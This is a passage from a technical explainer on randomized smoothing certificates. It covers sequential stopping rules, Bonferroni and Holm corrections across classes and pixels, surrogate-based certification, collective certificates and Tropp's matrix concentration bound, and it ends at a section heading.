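Not fixing the number of samples in advance saves more. Researchers usually want to know whether an image is robust at a preset radius r, meaning whether the vote share is above Φ(r/σ). For r = σ, this threshold is 0.841. Many images have vote shares far from the threshold. In an example from Voráček, the true share is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, and 1,000 samples already bring the chance of a wrong decision down to about two in a billion, so the other 99,000 of a fixed 100,000 would be wasted.

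A user who wants to check the bound after each vote and stop when it looks good needs a confidence sequence, which is a series of confidence intervals that all hold at once with probability at least 1 − α. Ordinary bounds are not enough because each check is another chance for error, and α limits the error probability of only a single check.

One way to build it is with the union bound. Each look gets its own failure probability, and these add up to α. If the user looks after every vote and gives the t-th look α/(t(t + 1)), the term ln(1/α) in the margin grows by about 2 ln t. Voráček looks only after 2, 4, 8, 16 votes and so on, and gives the k-th look α/(k(k + 1)). These fractions also add up to α. But k is now only log₂ t, so the extra term is about 2 ln(log₂ t), and the width of the interval is at most a constant times

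√((ln(1/α) + ln ln t) / t).

The last interval remains valid between looks, and since the sample has at most doubled, the delay adds only a constant factor. At the 17th look, after 131,072 votes, Hoeffding's margin is 35% wider than for a single planned look. Looking after every vote would make it more than twice as wide as for a single look. The double logarithm is unavoidable because the law of the iterated logarithm, a classical theorem about how far a running average strays from its mean, implies that no confidence sequence can shrink faster.

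Voráček's other construction tests each candidate share p with a betting game. A bet that the next vote goes to the class pays 1/p times the stake, and a bet against it pays 1/(1 − p) times. If p is the true share, no strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence of rounds, then implies that a gambler who starts with 1 has at most probability α of ever reaching 1/α. The user therefore discards p once the gambler's money reaches 1/α, which is 1,000 for α = 0.001.

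After H of t votes for the class, the gambler bets the fraction (H + ½)/(t + 1) of the money on the class and the rest on the other outcome. The added ½ keeps some money on an outcome that has not yet occurred, so its first occurrence does not bankrupt the gambler. The bets do not depend on p, so the same bets test every candidate value of p, and the values not ruled out always form an interval. If the votes are unanimous and the user wants to certify a radius of σ, the betting method can stop after 55 votes, whereas 40 would have been enough if the user had fixed that number in advance.

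Voráček compared both methods with an earlier adaptive scheme by Horváth and colleagues, which tries up to four sample sizes between 100 and 120,000 and gives each a quarter of α. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, the earlier scheme needed an average of 1,976 samples per image to decide robustness at radius 0.5, while the betting method needed 531 and the doubling method 635. At radius 2, the earlier scheme needed 4,623, the betting method 2,130 and the doubling method 2,670. The advantage varied with the network. After retraining, the betting method needed 3,932 samples at radius 2, against 4,760 for the earlier scheme.

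*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate comparison. The betting method took 1.2 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.8 for the fixed budget, and 25 seconds on ImageNet, compared with 124. Certified accuracy hardly changed on either dataset.

These savings depend on asking a yes-or-no question. When Voráček instead required an interval for the vote share no wider than 0.01, both methods used about 200,000 samples per image. Stopping early can still fully replace Certify at a preset radius, because the guarantee applies to each image separately and has the same α.

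### Averaging scores instead of votes

Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, average the network's class scores over the noisy runs instead of counting its votes for the highest-scoring class. Voting can add variance. If a class's score stays close to one half and moves only slightly with the noise, the vote still flips between 0 and 1 and has the largest possible variance, 1/4. Averaging the scores avoids this flipping, and the Lipschitz form of the radius also applies to these averages.

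The Clopper–Pearson bound needs yes-or-no outcomes and no longer applies, so Delattre and colleagues use the empirical Bernstein inequality. For hard votes, that inequality is slightly worse than Clopper–Pearson, as the table for 99,000 votes shows. If the scores had the same mean of 0.99 but a variance of 0.001, the radius would be 1.153 instead of 1.145.

If a score changes by at most L per unit of distance in the input, its variance under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate is at most σ²L², by the Gaussian Poincaré inequality. This bound does not depend on the number of input coordinates. A network with a smaller L therefore needs fewer samples for the same precision.

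Soft scores have the drawback of usually narrowing the gap between the leading class and the others. The softmax function, the standard way to turn a network's outputs into probabilities, gives every class a positive score. Sparsemax, an alternative, sets small scores to exactly zero and preserves more of the gap. Delattre and colleagues compute several versions of the scores from the same noisy runs and keep the version with the largest corrected margin. On CIFAR-10, with 100,000 samples, this raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 58.3% to 60.2%. On ImageNet, with 10,000 samples, it raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 51.6% to 53.9%. Their method also bounds the runner-up separately, so the variance may not account for all of the gain.

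Choosing the best of several bounds after seeing the samples raises the same problem as choosing the class from those samples. Strictly, α should be divided among the versions tried, but the algorithm does not do this. Dividing α among twenty versions would widen the main term of the margin by about 18%. The chosen version may also differ between an image and its attacked copy, whereas the certificate describes one fixed version.

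### How much radius does a smaller budget lose?

A user can also just take fewer samples and accept a smaller radius. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, worked out how much smaller. They approximate the Clopper–Pearson margin by z√(pA(1 − pA)/n), where z is 3.29 for α = 0.001, and insert it into the formula for the radius. The relative loss turns out to be nearly the same for a wide range of shares above 0.8, which gives the rule

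average radius with n samples ≈ (1 − 1.64z/√n) × average radius with unlimited samples.

The rule predicts that 10,000 samples retain 95% of the average radius, 1,000 retain 83% and 100 retain 46%. Seferis and colleagues checked it on networks that Cohen and colleagues had released. For σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the average radius was 0.501 with 10,000 samples, 0.430 with 1,000 and 0.276 with 100. On ImageNet, it was 0.734, 0.602 and 0.326. Reducing the number of samples from 10,000 to 100 therefore cut the average radius by about half.

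The rule approximates an average over images, so it gives no guarantee for any single image. The measured certificates still come from a Clopper–Pearson bound for each image, although the procedure uses the same votes to pick the class and to bound its share. The average also does not show which images lose most. With 100 samples at σ = 0.5, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.75, so every image that had a larger radius with more samples drops to 0.75 or less.

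Needing fewer samples matters more when each run takes a lot of compute. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a model that takes an image and a written prompt and replies in text. An attacker can alter the image so that the model complies with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Two replies rarely have identical wording, so if each distinct text counted as a class, few classes would get more than one vote. Seferis and colleagues therefore had a second language model label each reply as harmful or harmless. They added noise to the image, left the prompt unchanged and took the vote over the labels.

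The experiments used LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, with Google's Gemma 2 as the labeller. With σ = 0.5, the average radius from 100 samples was about 60% of the radius from 1,000 samples and half of the radius from 10,000. Certifying took 2.8 seconds with 100 samples, run in parallel on four graphics cards, and 38 seconds with 1,000. At least one prompt received no certificate because the model's replies to it were mostly harmful even without an attack.

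Seferis and colleagues prove that a lower bound above one half remains valid for the true share of harmless replies if the labeller is wrong less than half the time. Their proof assumes that the labeller mistakes harmful replies for harmless ones as often as the reverse. If it instead passes 10% of harmful replies as harmless and never errs the other way, it will label 91% of replies as harmless when only 90% are, and the bound can be too high. The certificate for the combined system is unaffected, but it guarantees only that the majority label will not change, so any single reply may still be harmful.

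### Certificates without sampling each image

Two methods from 2026 avoid running the network repeatedly on noisy copies of each new image. Lin and colleagues' Laplace-bridged smoothing runs the network once on the clean image. It then replaces all but the last layer with a linear approximation around that image and calculates how Gaussian noise would spread through it. This gives an approximate Gaussian distribution for the class scores, which also accounts for uncertainty in the last layer's weights. A formula called the Laplace bridge converts this into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. The method draws 100,000 such lists, counts how often the predicted class has the highest probability, and applies a Clopper–Pearson bound to the count. These draws take little compute because they don't involve running the network.

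Certification time fell from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and from 124 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. The largest speed-up was 494-fold, on a Raspberry Pi 4 (a small single-board computer), where the time for a compact network fell from 691 to 1.4 seconds.

The guarantee is an approximation, although Lin and colleagues describe it as formal. The confidence bound covers the random error in the Dirichlet draws, not the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the network's actual votes. Their theorem limits the error of the Dirichlet step when the scores vary little, but not the error of the linear approximation. They derive that approximation for small noise, whereas the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, has a length of about 28 at σ = 0.5.

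Their own results suggest that the difference is large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, they report that direct sampling at σ = 0.5 certified the correct class at any radius for only 8.4% of images. Laplace-bridged smoothing certified 85.4%, and it still certified 81.1% at radius 0.5, where direct sampling certified 0.8%. For most of the images, the two methods give different answers about whether the correct class has a majority under noise. Direct sampling counts the network's actual predictions on noisy samples, with an error of well under one percentage point at 100,000 samples, so the extra certificates cannot be sound guarantees for the smoothed classifier that Cohen and colleagues defined.

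In RRISE, Park and colleagues do the sampling in advance. They train a second network, the surrogate, on vote counts from earlier noisy runs to predict from a clean image how the votes under noise would divide. To correct for the surrogate's errors, they take a separate set of calibration images and compute a Clopper–Pearson bound for each by ordinary sampling. They record how far the surrogate's prediction exceeds each bound and choose a margin δ large enough to cover all but a small fraction γ of these excesses. For a new image with predicted top share q, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(q − δ). Computing it takes one run of the surrogate.

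RRISE replaced as many as 10,000 runs with one, and its certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling. After about 100,000 images, it has saved more computation than its preparation required. An earlier surrogate method by Bhardwaj and colleagues is also fast, but it has no calibration step or formal guarantee. On two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, RRISE certified 1.23 to 1.91 times as many images correctly as that method.

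RRISE has a proof, but its guarantee holds on average over images rather than for each image. Park and colleagues show that q − δ is a valid lower bound with probability at least 1 − β − γ, where β is the failure probability of the calibration bounds. The probability 1 − β − γ covers the random choice of both the calibration images and the new image. With Certify, any given image has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false radius, and a fresh batch of noise would probably correct it. With RRISE at the same overall level, one image in a thousand may get a false radius every time it is certified. A strict level also requires many calibration images, at least 1,999 for γ = 0.0005.

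The proof also assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the calibration set. An image that an attacker has already altered violates this assumption, and the attacker may look for inputs on which the surrogate is overconfident. Certify does not need the assumption, because it samples the network's votes on noisy copies of each image it is given.

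## Why do guarantees contain a factor for the number of classes or outputs?

A confidence bound with α = 0.001 may be wrong for one batch of samples in a thousand. A user who computes K such bounds and relies on all of them has K chances of being misled, and by the union bound the total risk can reach Kα. With 1,000 classes that total is 1, which guarantees nothing. The Bonferroni correction restores the guarantee by giving each of the K bounds a failure probability of α/K. Putting α/K into Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin

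√(ln(K/α) / 2n) = √((ln K + ln(1/α)) / 2n).

The number of bounds, K, affects the guarantee only through its logarithm. For K = 1,000 and α = 0.001, ln K and ln(1/α) are both 6.91, so the user needs twice as many samples for the same margin. If the number of samples stays at 1,000, the lower bound for 900 "cat" votes falls from 0.841 to 0.817. The maximum certified radius changes even less.

| Bounds that must hold together | Samples for the same Hoeffding margin | Ceiling at 100,000 samples |
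|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.00 | 3.81σ |
| 10 | × 1.33 | 3.74σ |
| 1,000 | × 2.00 | 3.64σ |
| 2,097,152 | × 3.11 | 3.52σ |

The last row is the number of pixels in a photograph of 2,048 by 1,024.

### When the union bound overcounts

The probability that at least one of two events happens is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both happen. The union bound leaves out the subtraction, so it is accurate when failures rarely coincide. If 1,000 independent bounds each fail once in a million batches, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009995, and the union bound gives 0.001. If each fails once in a thousand batches, the probability is 0.63, but the union bound gives 1. Independent failures must therefore also be rare for the union bound to be accurate.

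The correction can be far too strict when failures are correlated. If all 1,000 bounds always fail together, the chance of any failure is one in a million, a thousand times smaller than the user asked for. Even then, the correction only doubles the number of samples needed, because that number grows logarithmically with the number of bounds.

Each run votes for one class only, so an unusually low count for one class makes low counts for the others less likely. The union bound is therefore close to exact for errors of this kind. It can be looser for the pixels of an image, because their labels all come from the same noisy copies and neighbouring pixels tend to be wrong together.

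### How many classes does a certificate have to watch?

Certifying a radius requires a lower bound on the leading class's share of the votes and an upper bound that holds for every rival's share. Certify merges all the rivals into one class, so the number of classes does not affect it, but it abstains whenever the leading class has less than half the votes. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine et al., 2020) points out that Lecuyer and colleagues estimated every class score separately, which adds error as the number of classes grows. It also notes that the most prominent later implementations bound only the top class.

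Bounding the rival classes separately can give a much larger certified radius than merging them. In Voráček's comparison on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, the average certified radius was 0.50 with merged rivals and 0.61 with a separate bound on the runner-up. But a separate bound requires dividing α, and researchers disagree on how.

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, which covers graphs and other discrete inputs, give each of the K classes a failure probability of α/K. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, do the same and argue that using α/2 instead is an error. They attribute the error to Voráček, among others, and offer a counterexample. Voráček argues that two bounds are enough, one for the leading class and one for the rival with the most votes. That rival may not be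 the true runner-up, but it has at least as many votes as the true runner-up, so its upper bound is at least as high.

In Voráček's argument, the user has already fixed the leading class A from separate samples, as Certify does. Let B be the rival class with the largest true share. B is unknown, but it does not depend on the votes, so it is one fixed class. An upper bound computed from B's count with failure probability α/2 is below B's true share with probability at most α/2. The upper bound rises with the count, and the largest rival count is never below B's, so the bound computed from the largest rival count also fails to cover B's true share with probability at most α/2. Since B has the largest true share, a bound that covers B also covers every other rival. The lower bound on A uses the other α/2, so the total failure probability is at most α for any number of classes.

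So α/K is sufficient for this certificate but not necessary, because it gives a stronger result: K intervals that are all correct at once. Suppose the leading class has 40% of the votes and ten rivals have 6% each. If all eleven classes get a bound at α/2, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach 0.55%, more than five times the permitted 0.1%. But an error on the rivals' side affects the certificate only if all ten rivals fall well short of 6% in the same batch, which practically never happens.

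It is unclear whether the counterexample meets the condition that A was fixed beforehand. Delattre and colleagues describe it as a program that computes the probability of "an event" under a multinomial distribution (the distribution of vote counts over several classes), with and without the correction, but their description does not specify the event. The surrounding argument is about the chance that at least one of the intervals fails. In their general procedure, the leader is the class with the highest lower bound in the same batch of votes, so A is not fixed beforehand and the proof above does not apply.

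With ten equally likely classes, the leader is whichever class happened to get the most samples, and its lower bound at α/2 exceeds its true share with a probability of up to about 0.5%. A false radius would also require this lower bound to exceed the runner-up's upper bound, which is far less likely at 10,000 samples. The counterexample, as described, shows that α/2 does not make all the intervals hold, but not that the certificate fails when separate samples pick the leader.

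The dispute has little effect on the radius. The table assumes 10,000 votes at σ = 0.5, with 45% for the leading class, 20% for the runner-up and the rest spread among the other ImageNet classes.

| Treatment of the rivals (α = 0.001) | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Merged into one, single bound at α | none |
| 1,000 bounds at α/1,000 | 0.147 |
| 5 bounds at α/5 | 0.155 |
| 2 bounds at α/2 | 0.157 |
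| True shares, no sampling error | 0.179 |

Merging can also give a larger certified radius when nearly all the votes agree, as Delattre and colleagues found in their experiments, although in principle its certificate is looser. If the leading class has 99% of 100,000 votes and a single rival has the rest, merging loses nothing and can use all of α for one bound. The radius is then 1.145, compared with 1.144 when each bound uses α/2 and 1.135 when each uses α/1,000.

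### Grouping the classes

After settling on α/K, Delattre and colleagues try to reduce K. Their class partitioning method starts with 100 noisy runs. The most frequent class becomes the candidate leader, the second most frequent gets its own group, and the remaining classes form one large group. As long as the large group has more votes than the second class, the method moves the large group's most frequent class into its own group.

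The method then draws n fresh samples and counts votes by group. With K* groups, including the leader's, each bound is allowed a failure probability of α/K*. The highest upper bound among the rival groups bounds the runner-up's share. This is valid because a class cannot have a larger share than the group that contains it, and the groups do not depend on the fresh votes. Balancing the groups matters because a large group with many votes would raise this bound.

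On 500 ImageNet photographs, with σ = 0.5 and n = 10,000, class partitioning usually needed to correct for only three to five groups instead of 1,000 classes. It used no more runs of the network than the alternatives. At this noise level, α/1,000 certified more images at large radii, the merged bound certified more at small radii, and class partitioning was a compromise between the two. With more noise, when votes spread over many classes, class partitioning roughly matched α/1,000, and with little noise it stayed close to the merged bound. The gains were slightly larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, where the correction covers only ten classes.

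Class partitioning chooses its leading class from separate samples, so it meets the condition for using α/2. On the same fresh votes, the two-bound rule never gives a smaller radius than class partitioning, because it divides α by two instead of by three or more, and the largest count for a single rival never exceeds the largest count for a group. Grouping would still help a user who needs valid statements about all the classes.

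Another approach tries to identify the runner-up first. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) applies a ranking test by Hung and Fithian to the first batch of samples. If the test finds both a winner and a runner-up with confidence 1 − α, the procedure draws 100,000 fresh samples and computes Bonferroni-corrected bounds for those two classes. If it finds only a winner, the procedure merges the rivals as Cohen and colleagues do. The ranking test can be wrong, which adds to the risk that the bounds are wrong. Taking the largest rival count avoids this added risk because it doesn't require knowing which class is the true runner-up.

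### Two million pixels

A factor for the number of outputs is harder to avoid than one for the number of classes. In semantic segmentation, a network gives every pixel of an image a label such as "road" or "pedestrian". A user who relies on the whole label map needs every certified pixel to be right, and a guarantee for one pixel does not cover the others.

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer et al., 2021) describes two direct ways to extend the classification certificate to segmentation. The first treats each complete label map as a single class. This needs only one bound, but the identical map must appear in more than half of the noisy runs. If 100 pixels vary independently and each shows its usual label 95% of the time, the usual map appears in about 0.6% of runs. The second certifies each pixel separately, which leads to the multiple-testing problem. At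 α = 0.001 per pixel, a 2,048 by 1,024 pixel photograph could contain about 2,100 false certificates on average.

Their algorithm, SegCertify, keeps the separate tests but corrects for their number, and it can abstain on individual pixels. The user chooses a threshold τ of at least one half. A pixel receives a certified label only if the test shows that its leading class has a share above τ. All certified pixels have the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.67σ for τ = 0.75. Fischer and colleagues tested the method on street scenes from Cityscapes, everyday photographs from Pascal Context and three-dimensional point clouds from ShapeNet.

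For one large photograph, dividing a total failure probability of 0.001 equally among 2,097,152 pixels gives each pixel a failure probability of about 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. For a pixel whose label never changes, the user needs enough noisy copies n that 0.75ⁿ is below this figure, which takes 75 copies. A single pixel tested on its own would need 25. Testing all two million pixels therefore triples the number of copies, and 75 runs of the network cover the whole image because each copy provides a vote for every pixel.

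With 100 copies, a pixel tested on its own needs 89 votes for its leading class to clear the threshold. The Bonferroni correction raises this to 98.

SegCertify uses a correction that Sture Holm published in 1979, which is never stricter than Bonferroni's. For each pixel, it computes a p-value, the probability that a class with a true share of exactly τ would get at least as many votes as the pixel's leading class did. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/N, where N is the number of pixels, the second with α/(N − 1), the third with α/(N − 2), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its limit and certifies only the pixels before it.

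The chance of certifying at least one pixel by mistake is still at most α, even though later pixels face looser limits. Suppose that N₀ pixels truly fall short of the threshold, and consider the first of these that the procedure certifies. The pixels certified before it were all certified correctly, so there are at most N − N₀ of them, and its limit was therefore at most α/N₀. By the union bound, the chance that any of the N₀ pixels has a p-value of α/N₀ or less is at most α. The argument does not require the pixels to be independent.

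Holm's correction helps only a little in the example. Once 77% of the pixels have passed with 98 votes or more, 97 votes are enough for the rest, and once 97% have passed, 96 are enough. Like Bonferroni's correction, it does not exploit the fact that neighbouring pixels fail together. If the user knew in advance that the photograph consisted of 100-by-100 blocks whose pixels always succeeded or failed together, there would be only about 210 separate tests, and unanimous pixels would need 43 copies instead of 75.

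*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) builds on the same theorem to reduce abstentions. When a pixel's exact class is unstable under noise, the method tries to certify a broader category that contains that class. For example, a pixel that alternates between "car" and "truck" can still have a stable label of "vehicle".

The same tests can certify explanations. An attribution map scores each pixel by how much it influenced a classifier's decision, and small changes to the image can rearrange the map without changing the decision. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2025) turns the map into a segmentation by labelling a chosen percentage of pixels, those with the highest scores, "important" and the rest "not important". SegCertify's sampling then certifies each pixel's label or abstains. A 224-by-224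 photograph requires 50,176 tests, which multiplies the sample requirement by about 2.6.

Anani and colleagues applied this to twelve attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers. LRP and RISE best balanced the share of certified pixels, how well the maps located the relevant object, and how faithfully they reflected the classifier's behaviour. The certificate covers only the stability of a map, so a map that consistently highlights the wrong pixels would also pass.

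### One attack against many outputs

An attacker must choose one altered image that works against all the targeted pixels at once, but the certificates so far have assumed that the attacker can devote the whole perturbation to each pixel separately. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, ask how many outputs a single perturbation can change. A guarantee about that number is called a collective certificate.

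Suppose the labels of two pixels depend on separate halves of the image. Changing either label takes a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at least 0.8 in the relevant half, and the attacker's limit is 1.0 for the whole image. Certifying each pixel separately therefore guarantees neither label. But changing both would take a norm of at least √(0.8² + 0.8²), or about 1.13, so the attacker can change at most one.

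This cannot be shown with ordinary Gaussian noise, because its certificates are balls around the image. Any perturbation of length 1.0 lies outside both balls of radius 0.8, whatever part of the image it changes. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore use different noise for different outputs. When they smooth the labels in one part of the image, they add little noise nearby and much more far away. The certificate then gives each input coordinate a weight, which is low if the coordinate received a lot of noise. Finding the attacker's best division of the limit is an optimisation problem with linear constraints, and its solution is a lower bound on the number of labels that survive.

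Localised smoothing improves the geometry of the guarantee but still needs the statistical correction, because the certificate for every output rests on sampled votes and all the certificates must hold at once. Holm's procedure suits SegCertify, which runs the same yes-or-no test on each pixel. A method that needs a numerical lower bound for each output can use α/N instead. On image segmentation and graph node labelling, localised smoothing gave both higher accuracy and stronger certificates than the earlier methods.

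### Outputs that are vectors

Some networks return a list of numbers instead of labels, such as the positions of a car over the next two seconds. Bounding each of the q coordinates separately would require a failure probability of α/q for each one, or less if every coordinate needs both an upper and a lower bound. Using a single ball around the typical output avoids having to divide α.

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) defines the smoothed output at x as the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the network's outputs under noise. If a ball of radius R around this centre still contains more than half of the outputs after any permitted attack, then the smallest ball containing at least half of the outputs at the attacked input has a radius of at most R. These two balls overlap, because one contains more than half of the outputs at the attacked input and the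 other contains at least half. Their centres are the smoothed outputs before and after the attack, so the attack moves the smoothed output by at most 2R.

The only probability in this argument is the chance that an output lands in one particular ball. This chance is an ordinary vote share, so a vector with a million coordinates needs no more statistical correction than one with two. Having many coordinates may still make R large, since the total length of a vector with many noisy entries varies more.

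A single ball summarises the plausible outputs poorly when they fall into separate groups. For example, a driver waiting at a junction may turn left in front of an oncoming car or let it pass, but nobody would take the average of the two paths. In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) sort the noisy outputs into M clusters and average within each one after discarding outliers. The smoothed predictor picks a cluster with probability proportional to its size and returns its average.

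Their certificate needs three bounds per cluster: a lower and an upper bound on the share of outputs in the cluster's region, and a lower bound on the share inside a smaller box. With M clusters, each bound gets a failure probability of α/(3M). As in Certify, one batch of samples determines the regions and a fresh batch supplies the counts. Two clusters require six bounds, which raises the Hoeffding sample requirement by about 26%. The 40 numbers in each predicted path do not affect the correction, because landing inside a 40-dimensional box is a single event.

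In a driving-simulator test with 200 inputs, Figueiredo and colleagues let a simulated car proceed if the predictor gave a probability of at least 95% that the other driver would wait. Both drivers went, making the decision risky, in 2.5% of cases with clustering, 7.5% with plain averaging and 16.5% with averaging after removing outliers. They list as a limitation that the guarantee can become looser as the number of clusters grows. The union bound is probably a minor part of this. Each extra cluster also adds boundaries that an attack may push outputs across, and the certificate must allow for the worst case at each.

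### One photograph or a whole test set

Cohen and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The failure probability of 0.001 applies to each of the 500 photographs separately, not to the 49% accuracy.

Across the test set, the union bound limits the chance of at least one false certificate to 50%. If each certificate had the full 0.1% chance of being false, with fresh noise for every photograph, the actual chance would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. A user who wants all 500 certificates to be right must run each at α/500, which lowers the ceiling from 3.81σ to 3.65σ.

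Certified accuracy doesn't require anything so strict, because a few false certificates hardly change the percentage. If each of 500 photographs has at most a 0.001 chance of error, the probability of five or more errors is below 0.0002. Sampling noise is therefore very unlikely to have inflated the 49% by more than four photographs, or 0.8 percentage points.

The choice of photographs adds a larger uncertainty. If the 500 were a random sample from a much larger collection, a 95% confidence interval for the certified accuracy on that collection would run from about 44.5% to 53.5%. Narrowing this interval would require more photographs rather than more noisy copies of each. The interval would not apply to other kinds of photographs, whereas the guarantee for a single input holds for any image, provided that the user draws the noise independently of it.

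### The same noise for every input

An operator can save time by drawing 100,000 noise patterns once and adding the same patterns to every image. The confidence bound is as good as before for any image chosen without regard to the patterns. But an attacker who learns the patterns, for instance because the random seed is public, can search for an image on which they are unrepresentative. The operator then needs a bound that holds simultaneously for all of the infinitely many possible images.

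The standard way to extend the union bound to infinitely many inputs is to use a covering net, a finite set of points such that every input of interest lies close to one of them. If the inputs of interest form a ball of radius r in d dimensions, and "close" means within a distance s, we can build a net by choosing points in the ball one at a time, each more than s from all the earlier ones, until no more fit. Every input in the ball is then within s of a chosen point, because otherwise we could have added it to the set.

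To count its points, put a small ball of radius s/2 around each one. These small balls do not overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius r + s/2. Volume in d dimensions is proportional to the radius to the power d, so the number of points is at most

((r + s/2) / (s/2))ᵈ = (1 + 2r/s)ᵈ.

The union bound over the net uses the logarithm of this number, d ln(1 + 2r/s), which grows in proportion to d and so is of a different order from the factors for classes and pixels. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 input values, r = 1 and s = 0.1 give a logarithm of about 458,000. A Hoeffding margin of 0.01 then requires about 2.3 billion samples for the whole net, compared with about 35,000 for one image. With 100,000 samples, even a unanimous vote would give a lower bound of only 0.01.

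Choosing the points more carefully cannot improve the bound much. A ball of radius s covers at most a fraction (s/r)ᵈ of the larger ball of radius r, so any net needs at least (r/s)ᵈ points, and the logarithm of that number also grows linearly with d. The union bound overcounts, possibly by a lot, because it treats errors on neighbouring images as separate, when they nearly coincide if the network's scores change little from one image to the next. Exploiting this overlap requires some knowledge of the network.

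Extending a bound from the points of a net to the inputs between them requires a limit on how fast the scores change. If a score changes by at most L per unit of distance and every input lies within distance s of a net point, moving from an input to the nearest net point changes both the sample average and the true mean by at most Ls. An extra margin of 2Ls therefore covers the gap. A hard vote, which goes to a single class, can flip over an arbitrarily small distance, so a net alone gives no guarantee for hard votes at the inputs between its points.

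Certify needs no net, although its certificate covers infinitely many attacks. The operator receives an image x, then draws fresh noise and bounds one vote share at x. The half-space theorem extends that bound to every x + δ within the radius without further sampling, so K is 1. If someone later submits one of those altered images, the operator must draw new noise to find the smoothed classifier's answer, and that prediction has its own failure probability. By the union bound, the chance that the certificate or the prediction is wrong is at most 2α.

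## Where does the matrix-size factor come from when the weights are random?

Existing confidence bounds on a vote share apply to a vote over noisy weights at a single input, whatever the size of the network. The size of the weight matrices starts to matter when researchers want to work out in advance how much weight noise a network can tolerate on every possible input.

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input vector z by a weight matrix W and then applies a simple function to each entry of the result, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding noise U to the weights adds Uz to the product. The spectral norm ‖U‖ is the largest factor by which U can stretch any vector, so Uz is at most ‖U‖ times as long as z.

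Suppose that U is an h × h matrix whose entries are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ. For a fixed z of length 1, Uz has h independent Gaussian entries, and its length is close to σ√h. But z depends on the input, and U stretches some directions more than others. For large h, the largest stretch is about 2σ√h. With h = 1,000, U stretches a typical direction by about 32σ and the worst one by about 63σ. The factor √h is therefore a real effect of having many noisy weights. The standard bound on ‖U‖ multiplies √h by the square root of a logarithm.

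### How the factor 2h arises

The standard bound comes from Tropp (2010), in *User-friendly tail bounds for sums of random matrices*. For the matrix U it reads

P(‖U‖ ≥ t) ≤ 2h · exp(−t² / (2hσ²)).

The proof follows the Chernoff method, with matrices in place of numbers. It starts with a symmetric matrix X that has 2h rows, with U in the top right corner, U with its rows and columns swapped in the bottom left corner, and zeros elsewhere. A symmetric matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues are the stretch factors, which may be negative. The largest eigenvalue of X equals ‖U‖.

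The matrix exponential exp(θX) keeps these directions and replaces each eigenvalue μ with exp(θμ). By Markov's inequality, P(‖U‖ ≥ t) is at most the mean of exp(θ‖U‖) divided by exp(θt), for any θ > 0. The mean of exp(θ‖U‖), the largest eigenvalue of exp(θX), is hard to compute, so the proof uses the trace of exp(θX) instead. The trace is the sum of all 2h eigenvalues, and it is at least as large as the largest one because they are all positive. This step resembles a union bound, with eigenvalues in place of events.

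For votes, independence splits the mean of the exponential into a product. This fails for matrices, because the exponential of a sum equals the product of the exponentials only if the matrices commute, meaning that the order of multiplication makes no difference. Rudolf Ahlswede and Andreas Winter found a way round this in 2002, but for U their method would put h²σ² in the exponent instead of hσ². Tropp used a theorem about traces that Elliott Lieb proved in 1973 to obtain

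E[trace of exp(θX)] ≤ 2h · exp(θ²hσ²/2).

Dividing by exp(θt) and choosing θ = t/(hσ²) gives the bound.

### What the factor costs

The same argument shows that the mean of ‖U‖ is at most σ√(2h ln(2h)), by a formula in Tropp's later monograph, *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015). The table compares this bound with the true mean, which is about 2σ√h.

| Rows h | Bound on the mean norm | Bound divided by 2σ√h |
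|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.26σ√h | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.90σ√h | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 4.45σ√h | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.39σ√h | 2.7 |

The overestimate is only in the mean of ‖U‖. An older inequality, which Tropp presents alongside his own, has no dimension factor. It states that the probability of ‖U‖ differing from its mean by t or more is at most 2 · exp(−t²/(2σ²)). For h = 1,000, the norm is within 3.9σ of its mean of about 63σ with probability at least 99.9%.

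The factor 2h comes from the trace, but the trace alone loosens the bound only slightly. For h = 1,000, using the exact mean of the trace would give a bound within about 5% of 2σ√h. The looseness comes mainly from combining the trace with Lieb's theorem, whose bound on that mean is exact only when the matrices in the sum commute.

### When the logarithm is real

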